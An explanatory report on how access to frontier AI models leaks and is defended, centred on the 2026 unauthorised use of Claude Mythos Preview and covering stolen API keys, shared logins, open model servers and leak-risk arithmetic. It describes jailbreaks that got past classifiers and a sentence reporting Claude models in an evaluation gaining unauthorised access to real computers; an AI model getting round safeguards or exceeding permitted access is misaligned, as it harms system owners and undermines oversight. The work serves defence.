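# Unintended users and model theft: how access to frontier AI systems leaks and how it is defended

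## What a frontier model is and the three ways to lose control of it

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. This definition comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how companies could protect such models from theft. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Customers do not normally get a copy of the model. They send questions over the internet to the machines that run it and receive answers. Because the model stays on those machines, its developer can choose who uses it, refuse to help with some things, and switch the service off.

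Outsiders can undo that arrangement by getting into the service without permission, by copying the model's behaviour from its answers, or by stealing the model. These leave the developer with very different amounts of control, because of what the developer holds and what happens to a customer's question.

### Weights and inference

Training a model produces a file of numbers, the **model weights**. Each number sets how strongly one part of a neural network acts on another, and together they contain what the model has learned. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture is the order and layout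 of these operations, and **inference** is running a trained model in this way.

The computer needs the weights in readable form while it runs the model. Some methods can calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So a company that sells a model's answers has to keep a readable copy of the weights on a running machine. It also cannot disconnect that machine from outside networks, because paying customers expect the service to be always online.

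Weights are worth stealing because they cost a great deal to make and little to run. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers know, and the thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

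### One request, there and back

When a programmer at an insurance company asks a model why a billing program keeps crashing, the programmer's software sends the question to an **API** (application programming interface), the interface that connects customers' software to models on the provider's servers. The software also sends a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account but not the person using it. The provider checks that the key is valid and that the account may use the requested model.

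Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes two kinds of server that do the rest of the work. An API server receives the question and cuts it into tokens. An inference server, fitted with specialised chips, runs the model on those tokens and produces new ones, which go back through the API server to the programmer as an answer. The customer's words pass through both machines, but the weights are only ever on the inference server, and only text crosses the internet.

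These machines often belong to a cloud company such as Amazon, which then checks the accounts and guards the building for the developer.

The question is also subject to **safeguards**, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system of classifiers, separate AI programs that look for signs of misuse. Classifiers that use little compute screen all the traffic and pass the few suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more, which judge each answer in the context of the whole conversation. The system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

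A filter can pass a question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to send risky questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. The company admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to be over-cautious, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable would normally answer a programmer's question about a crashing billing program. If the crash came from a security hole and the programmer asked how someone might exploit it, Opus would probably answer instead.

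Finally, the provider may keep a record of traffic. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can spot attacks that run across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing may keep that agreement for now, even though the company has also lifted some of its safeguards for them.

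### Limited release

When checking an account, the provider can require more than a valid key. In a **limited release**, the provider offers a model only to organisations or people it has chosen. When Amazon's cloud began offering Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to organisations on an initial list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

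Vetted customers sometimes get the same model as the public with fewer restrictions, so a separate product name does not always mean separate weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while Mythos is for organisations that have passed a check. Google similarly lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cybersecurity restrictions, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, trained a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and offered it at first to a few approved customers. It had also planned to release its general model Astra widely while keeping the full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access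 to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

### Three losses

In **unauthorised use**, the model stays on the provider's servers and the outsider sends it requests like any other user. The provider can cut off all access, but it may know too little about its users to block only some of them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access on 1 July.

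In **copying**, an outsider, who may be a paying customer, collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. This technique is called distillation. The provider can see the questions arrive and close the accounts that send them, but it cannot control the copy, which runs on someone else's machines with whatever safeguards its maker chooses to add.

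**Theft of the weights** gives the outsider the model itself. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can use the model, in RAND's words, "without restrictions or monitoring". The outside classifiers stay on the provider's servers. The refusals that the developer trained into the weights come with the file, but the outsider can weaken them by training the model further.

| | Can the provider cut off access? | Does the provider see the use? | Do safeguards still apply? | How long does the loss last? |
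|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Yes, once it notices | Usually, though perhaps under someone else's name | Yes, those set for the account | Until the provider closes the account |
| Copying from answers | It can stop the questions but not the copy | It sees the questions but not the use of the copy | On the questions; on the copy, only what its maker adds | As long as the copy exists |
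| Theft of the weights | No | No | Outside filters do not; trained refusals do until someone removes them | As long as any copy of the file exists |

The durations in the table are for access to a model, but harm can last longer. If an outsider uses a model for one afternoon to develop a working attack on a piece of software, they still have the attack after the provider closes the account. One kind of loss can also lead to another. Someone with a borrowed login can collect the model's answers and use them to train a copy, which the provider can't shut down by closing the account.

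### Unintended users, jailbreaks and open models

An **unintended user** is anyone using a model whose provider did not mean to give them access. Their motive doesn't matter, so a bored student and a foreign spy both count. A separate problem is when a customer with intended access gets help that the provider meant to withhold, usually through a **jailbreak**, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

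The evidence on how well filters resist jailbreaks is good but needs careful reading. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on Perez and Sharma's classifiers, nobody got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. That result would still hold if an attacker had got three such answers, and three might be enough for the attacker's purposes. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The company thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

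An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone may download. It has no unintended users in the sense above, since the developer chose to let anyone use it.

Three short cases test whether these lines hold.

A contractor works for a company with access to Mythos and shares the login with a friend. The friend is an unintended user, while the contractor is an intended user who has broken the rules. The provider may see every request the friend makes, but under the contractor's name. The friend doesn't need a jailbreak because the provider has already lifted the relevant safeguards for that account. The provider can end the friend's access by closing the account, but only if someone notices the sharing.

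A paying customer of Fable might find a prompt that gets past the cybersecurity filter. The provider meant to admit this customer, and nobody has taken anything from its servers, so there is no unintended user and no theft. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, once, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic responded with a new classifier to block the technique. The line between getting past a filter and gaining unintended access is less clear here, because Fable and Mythos share their weights, and a customer who defeats Fable's filter reaches some of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. The harm to the owner of a hacked computer is also the same whether the attacker borrowed a login or found a clever prompt. The provider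 still has to distinguish the two, because better checks on people won't block the prompt, and better filters won't stop someone using a login for which it has switched the filters off.

Someone who downloads leaked weights from a public website is an unintended user, even though somebody else probably stole them. No account check can reach this person, and every "no" in the bottom row of the table applies. Such leaks have happened. RAND cited press reports about leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. It judged that at least one of the two, perhaps both, ranked among the strongest models then in existence and could not be recalled. Like a user of an open-weight model, the downloader runs the model on their own hardware, with no filter outside the model and no record at the developer. But the developer of an open-weight model chose to release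 it, and had the chance to ask beforehand whether it was safe to do so.

### Why secrecy became a safety matter

Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their weights, since a rival who obtained them could avoid the cost of training. In 2024 RAND added a second reason, a growing concern that future models might pose risks to national security.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and critical infrastructure providers because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Unauthorised users gained access that April. In June, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it did not want such vetting to become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

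OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, one of the models developers are withholding, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Shao. They also used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them new. Someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could use such an attack to take complete control of the machine. Defenders need to know about the same flaws to repair them, so whether the model does good or harm depends largely on who gets to use it first.

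Safeguards have also become a condition of release. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had held back new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them, and that it had restricted its own staff's use of one model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If a developer considers a model fit for public use only with its classifiers in place, it must also consider a stolen copy without them unfit.

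This argument has limits. The commercial motive remains, since OpenAI sees security customers as an important route to more business sales, and a model offered only to approved customers is also a product. The danger of losing a model also depends on what everyone else can already get. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the comparison is the right one. Secrecy protects the public only while a model can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot, and that gap is widest when the model is new.

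## How unintended users get in

A limited release depends on the provider's checks of the key and the account. In the cases below, outsiders got in without breaking either check. They used someone else's key, used a key that gave more access than its issuer intended, or found a server that had no checks. In the best-known case, a handful of hobbyists began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it.

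### The Mythos Preview incident

People outside Anthropic knew about its Mythos model before the launch. Fortune was the first to report that the model existed, after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The leaked material included a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the leak to human error and a misconfigured content management system, the software a company uses to prepare its web pages. The lapse gave nobody access to the model, but people who hunt for unreleased models now knew that it existed.

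A second leak, from a company called Mercor, gave them an idea of where to look. Mercor hires experts to help train AI models for several leading developers. According to Halborn's *Explained*, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, an open-source program that Mercor used, and stole logins to Mercor's systems. The attackers took an estimated four terabytes of data, including internal messages, database records and source code. Some of the data showed how Anthropic names its tools.

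On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. The announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, listed eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) explained that the programme was meant to let software makers test their defences with the model before attackers had anything like it.

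The outsiders, who got in the same day, belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, using bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that developers have left in public. According to Bloomberg's reporting, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, which gave them permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group then made "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models and on details from the Mercor breach.

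The group used Mythos regularly for the next two weeks. Bloomberg's source said they gave it tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg made this public on 21 April in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or extended beyond that vendor. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Bloomberg's report, still described the group as having access. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, noted that nobody had identified the vendor and that the full extent of the access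 was unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the public doesn't know when the access ended or how many people had it.

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from one anonymous person, who showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the access was real but much weaker evidence of how the group got in, and they can't show what else the members asked the model to do. In the passage on Slashdot, the source also appears to be the contractor, who had an obvious interest in describing the incident as harmless.

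### A guessed address or a changed name

Reports differ on what the group did on 7 April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group used the contractor's credentials to enter and the Mercor details to find the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* puts more emphasis on a guessed web address. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says a worker breached a protected environment and then gave colleagues access to the model.

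Some of these may describe the same act. An API request goes to a web address and includes the name of the model the customer wants, sometimes in the address itself. A journalist's source could therefore easily use "guessing the location" and "changing the name" to mean the same thing.

In any of these versions, guessing the model's name can't have been enough to get access. A model's name is hard to keep secret because engineers write it into code, bills and documentation. If the group sent a correct name and got an answer, the server must also have accepted the credentials sent with it. Authentication establishes whose account is making a request, while authorisation determines what that account may do. The contractor's credentials were genuine, so authentication worked as designed.

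It is unclear whether authorisation failed. The contractor's employer may have had permission to test Mythos, in which case the server worked as Anthropic intended and the failure was a worker sharing access with friends. Alternatively, Anthropic or the vendor may have given evaluators general permission for preview models and never narrowed it for Mythos. A commenter on Slashdot suspected this second explanation, which would help explain how the group got access to so many other unreleased models. The group's need to guess the model's location is weak evidence for it too, since someone assigned to test Mythos would presumably have known where it was. Only the access logs, which Anthropic and its vendor hold, could settle this.

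If the permission was too broad, Anthropic could have stopped the group by refusing every account except a short list allowed to use Mythos, however well the group guessed the address. If the contractor was authorized to use Mythos, Anthropic would have needed a way to tell the contractor from the contractor's friends. Underhill suggests, among other things, addresses that outsiders can't predict. These would have slowed the group down on launch day, but they wouldn't have stopped an insider who could look the address up.

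The group's two weeks of use also suggest a failure to detect it, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), argued that a company with so dangerous a model would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent detection of unusual behaviour. Williams took the lapse as a sign that Anthropic was restricting Mythos more because it lacked computing capacity than for security. That doesn't follow, since a company can sincerely believe a model is dangerous and still monitor it badly, but Williams is right about the gap in detection. Classifiers that look for harmful requests wouldn't normally flag someone building a website. To catch this group, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to check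 which models the account normally used, what its owner was supposed to be testing, and whether it was active in several places at once.

### Stolen API keys

Thieves don't need a cooperative insider like the one the hobbyists had, because an API server treats anyone who sends a valid key as the customer. Programmers often leak keys accidentally by publishing code that contains them.

In *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, a security company that scans public code for passwords and keys, counted about 29 million secrets newly exposed on GitHub in 2025. Leaks of credentials for AI services rose 81% in a year, to more than 1.2 million. Nobody knows how many of these credentials thieves used, and many of them are for small services that have nothing to do with frontier models. But owners often don't cancel leaked credentials. In its previous annual report, GitGuardian found that 70%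 of the secrets it had seen leak in 2022 still worked.

Attackers also steal keys with malware. The LiteLLM compromise was especially concerning because companies use LiteLLM to connect their software to models from many providers, so one installation may hold keys for all of them.

A stolen key has resale value because the victim pays for whatever the thief does with it. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an early case in May 2024 and called the practice "LLMjacking". The company estimated that an attacker making full use of a victim's account could run up a bill of more than $46,000 a day.

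A Microsoft lawsuit gives the clearest picture of how such a business works. In December 2024 the company sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the network collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI Service. Some members wrote tools for getting around the safeguards. Others adapted the tools and sold them, along with access and instructions, to people who wanted to make forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft could see the traffic on its own service.

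This kind of theft usually begins with the customer failing to keep the key secret. The provider's check then accepts the key because it is valid, even though the wrong person is using it. Customers can reduce the damage by using credentials that expire within hours, or by having the provider accept a key only from their own network. A spending limit caps the bill but doesn't keep anyone out. Providers can also cancel leaked keys. GitHub scans public code for recognisable keys and alerts the companies that issued them, which helps when keys are published carelessly but not when malware steals them.

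A stolen key opens only the models that its account may use, so nearly all of those million-odd leaked credentials would be useless for reaching Mythos. A thief would need a key from an approved organisation. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that there were about 50 of these organisations in April and that Anthropic had approved 150 more, in 15 countries, by 2 June, bringing the total to about 200. Each has its own staff, contractors and software that could leak a key.

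### Shared accounts

Sometimes the account's owner shares the access. A worker lends a login to a colleague whose own request for access is still pending, or a team shares one key to avoid the trouble of applying for five. On one reading, the Mythos incident was also a case of account sharing.

Good measurements of account sharing are hard to find because a shared account that breaks no other rules looks like one busy customer. The provider sees a valid login, and the account often belongs to an organisation with many employees, so use by several people in several cities doesn't prove unauthorised sharing.

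People can share credentials when nothing checks who is using them. Security advisers usually recommend multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. This works well against theft but does little to prevent sharing, because a willing owner can read the code out to a friend. A credential that stays inside one physical device is better, because the owner has to hand over the device or have the friend come and use it. Giving each person a separate account doesn't prevent sharing, but it lets the provider trace a request to one responsible person and end that person's access without cutting off the whole organisation.

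### Model servers left open

Many organisations and hobbyists run open-weight models on their own machines, which in effect makes them small model providers. Anyone may download such a model, but a stranger who uses it on someone else's machine without permission is an unintended user.

Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in an office, by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Its owner can change one setting to let other devices connect. If nothing blocks connections from the internet, anyone can then connect without a password. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Not all of them were reachable at once, and a home computer whose internet address changed could be counted more than once. A much shorter search by Cisco's security researchers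 in 2025 found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, roughly a fifth of which were serving models to anyone who connected.

In a campaign that Pillar Security described in January 2026, criminals scanned the internet for unprotected AI servers, tested what they found, and passed the working ones to a marketplace that sold access. Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers it had set up.

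The outsider gets free computing power and can hide behind somebody else's address. They usually don't get a more capable model, since they could have downloaded the same weights. The exception is an open server that passes requests on to a commercial provider using its owner's key. The outsider can then use the key without ever seeing it, and the requests look to the provider as if they come from a paying customer.

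The server had no access check. A password, or a firewall that refused connections from outside the owner's network, would have kept strangers out. The owner is mostly responsible, though software makers have some influence through the defaults they choose. Ollama's default is safe, but changing one setting makes the server public.

### Provider, supplier or customer

None of these routes required breaking into a frontier developer's own servers. Keys usually leak from customers, customers' staff share accounts, and the owners of open servers have often never dealt with a frontier developer. The Mythos incident involved a compromised open-source program, a training contractor that used it, and a worker at a separate evaluation company. The Next Web called this "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure".

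That division is partly fair, but it understates how much the provider controls. Anthropic chose its vendors and could decide which models their accounts could access. It also had lapses that were not a supplier's fault, including the publicly readable database and, as Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) pointed out, the accidental exposure of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, only weeks before the Mythos story.

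David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Giving that many people access almost certainly makes a leak more likely, but it doesn't explain this one well. The access reportedly came through someone who tested models for Anthropic, and a developer would have needed testers even if it had given Mythos to no partners.

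Testers' access is hard to secure. They need models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, but they may work on systems that the developer doesn't run. Anthropic had trouble with such a system again that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computers. The April incident had involved people gaining access to a model, but the weak point then was also an outside company's system.

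A provider can limit what one lost credential gives access to, and for how long, even though it can't stop every contractor from talking or every customer from publishing a key. The contractor's credentials apparently gave access to Mythos and several other unreleased models for two weeks. Anthropic and its vendor could have prevented that, regardless of who first leaked the secret.

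## What changes when outsiders have access, even harmless ones

Nobody has publicly reported any harm from the hobbyists' two weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. The incident still alarmed security professionals, who believed that unauthorised use raises risk even when the users mean well. Of the five arguments for that view, some show that the group's own use made harm more likely, while others show only that the group had found a weakness that was dangerous whether or not the group used it.

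### Five arguments and the best replies

A criminal could have got in the same way, by bribing the contractor for the login or stealing it with malware on the contractor's laptop. But the weakness existed before the hobbyists used it, and their use may even have made Anthropic safer, since it led to an investigation.

That would be a better defence if the hobbyists had reported the weakness they found. They didn't, so it stayed open for two weeks while more people knew about it. In this case, their harmless use was mainly a sign of the danger and added only a little to it.

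Access also spreads, because a member of a chat group can pass a login to a friend, lose it to malware or sell it. There is a market for such access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists "illegal API resellers" among the things that have made AI-assisted attacks cheaper. The model's answers can spread too, and an answer containing a working attack is useful to people who never use the model.

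In the hobbyists' favour, nobody can attack anything with the code for a simple website. They also had a reason to keep the group small, since each new member made them more likely to lose access. The secret still lasted only two weeks before someone gave a reporter a live demonstration. The group created this risk of the secret spreading, though not the weakness itself.

A provider may also relax its safeguards and monitoring for people it trusts, and an outsider using a vetted professional's account gets those relaxed settings. Misuse of such an account can be hard to spot because it can look like the work the provider meant to allow. A hospital's security team might ask a model to attack the hospital's own network, for example, and an impostor on the team's account could send the same request. A short list of vetted accounts should still be easier to watch than a public service, and the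 provider can search its stored traffic afterwards. The concern applies to limited releases in general, but it is unproven in the hobbyists' case because nobody outside Anthropic and its vendor knows which safeguards applied to their account.

Outside access can also shorten the head start that a limited release gives defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI and its co-signatories wrote in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before attacks became more widespread and sophisticated. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and released the fixes in the same week that Bloomberg reported the unauthorised access. For nearly all of the two weeks the group had access, people were therefore using a browser with flaws that Mythos could find. The group could have searched for them because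 Firefox's source code is public.

It says it didn't, and building a website doesn't reduce defenders' lead. This argument applies only to outsiders who attack something or pass their access to people who do.

Finally, the provider loses track of who has the capability. Its knowledge was already inexact, because its list named organisations and not their thousands of employees. Not knowing does no harm by itself, but when the list is wrong by an unknown amount, it is harder for Anthropic to decide well which accounts to close and when to offer the model more widely, and for its partners to decide how fast to patch.

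Suspicion of unauthorized access can do harm even if it turns out to be mistaken. The White House imposed its June export restrictions on Mythos partly because it feared a China-linked group had gained access, according to a Semafor report relayed by O'Brien in *China may have accessed Mythos*, for The Verge. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the group had access, but customers lost the models for nearly three weeks. A provider that can't account for its own users will struggle to rebut such a suspicion.

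### The chance of at least one leak

Some arithmetic shows when having thousands of users makes a leak "bound to happen", in David Lindner's phrase. Suppose that 2,000 people have access and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year, whether by sharing a login, publishing a key or falling for a fake email. Suppose also that one person's leak has no bearing on another's. Each person then keeps the access safe with probability 0.999, and all 2,000 do so with probability 0.999^2000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one leak is

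1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

These inputs are invented, as nobody has published a measured leak rate for people with access to a restricted model. The answer depends heavily on both of them:

| People with access | 0.01% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 20,000 | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The diagonals nearly match because the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of leaks, which is the number of people multiplied by the chance that each one leaks. In the original example this is two. Cutting the list to a tenth helps a provider as much as making each person a tenth as likely to leak, and either would bring Lindner's near-certainty down to 18%.

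The calculation also shows why a small group of outsiders can matter. Nobody has checked or trained them, and they have already broken one rule. If ten hobbyists each had a 5% chance of passing the access on, the chance that at least one would do so would be 40%, about the same as for 500 approved people at 0.1% each.

The weakest assumption is that leaks are independent. Colleagues share an employer, a login system and often the same bad habits, so their leaks tend to happen together. If each person's average chance of leaking stays at 0.1%, this clustering makes at least one leak less likely. Suppose security across the whole programme is equally likely to be good, with a 0.01% chance of a leak per person, or bad, with a 0.19% chance. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak is 18% with good security and 98% with bad, which averages to 58% instead of 86%. In the extreme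 case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance is only 0.1%. Clustered leaks are rarer but larger, because several people's access leaks at once.

A shared supplier adds its own risk to that of individual mistakes. If only 20 people are approved and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the overall chance is about 2%. If they all depend on a vendor with a 5% chance of a breach that exposes the model, the overall chance rises to about 7%, and removing people from the list can't bring it below 5%. The Mythos incident looks more like this case.

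A leak also doesn't always lead to an attack. If one leak in twenty reached somebody able and willing to do serious damage, the 86% in the first example would mean about a 10% chance that such a person got access. That is much lower, but still alarming for a dangerous model.

### Did China already have it?

Lindner went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got access, "it's already been breached by China". If he meant that Chinese intelligence could have got in, that is easy to believe, because a state agency has more skill, money and patience than a chat group. But the forum's access doesn't show that China did get in, because the hobbyists relied on a member's working login rather than skill, and a Chinese agency may not have had such a login.

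The hobbyists' success still makes Chinese access more likely, because it suggests that the controls were weak, and weak controls help everyone who tries. Suppose that the controls were equally likely to be weak or strong. If they were weak, the hobbyists had a 30% chance of getting in and a Chinese agency had a 60% chance. If they were strong, the chances were 2% and 10%. Before the news about the hobbyists, the chance of Chinese access would be 35%. The news makes it 94% likely that the controls were weak, which raises the chance of Chinese access to 57%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how much Lindner's reasoning can raise the estimate. The news wouldn't raise it at all if China had a way in that didn't depend on these controls, such as a spy on Anthropic's staff.

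The access logs could make the inference much stronger or weaker. If they showed that the vendor's staff had broad permission to use preview models for many months, or that other unexplained accounts had gained access the same way, Chinese access would look considerably more likely. Connections from machines that investigators already associate with Chinese intelligence would be direct evidence. If only one contractor's login had ever reached Mythos through the vendor, and only from places where the group's members live, Lindner's argument would be much weaker.

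Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor. That is only weak evidence against Chinese access, because the company apparently hadn't noticed the hobbyists either, and a state would hide better. The White House's reported suspicion is the closest thing to public evidence that China did get in. It is also weak, because it reached the public second-hand and O'Brien discusses it in terms of the later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

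A security chief executive quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* argued that "we must assume that our adversaries already have access" to frontier models or to slightly older ones. This is a sensible assumption when deciding how quickly to patch a network, because the patches are worth having even if it is wrong, but it isn't evidence about who used Mythos in April.

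### What Mythos Preview could do

All of these risks grow with the model's abilities. The best-controlled measurements of Mythos Preview's abilities come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

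A harder test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that the model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run physical equipment. Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that a newer version solved both, The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

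These networks were easier to attack than most real targets because nobody was defending them, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Small, weakly defended companies are common, so this is already a serious capability for an outsider to have.

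Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 AI-found flaws in Firefox as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla also published another batch of AI-found bugs, one of which was 20 years old. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, whether or not anyone has a working attack. Mozilla usually judges severity from how the program crashes, without building an attack to check. An attacker would generally have to chain several flaws together to take over the browser. Mozilla also saw in its logs that models repeatedly tried a type of attack that an earlier redesign had blocked.

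Mythos also had help. Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 to build a system for directing models at particular files and testing what they reported, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". The number of bugs and the speed of finding them were new. This affects defenders and attackers differently, because a defender has to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only a few that work together.

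The most dramatic claim, and the hardest to assess, came from Senator Mark Warner, who said at a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official later said only that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during testing. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) points out that intelligence agencies were testing their own defences, and that the official didn't claim the model had exploited anything within hours. We don't know how many systems the agencies tested or what access they gave the model at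 the start, so we can't conclude that a hobbyist with the same login could have broken into any of them.

### "Not uniquely good"

In June, after the government's directive cut off users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 security experts signed a letter asking for access to be restored. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they were right, an outsider with access to Mythos gained little beyond what an ordinary subscription would provide.

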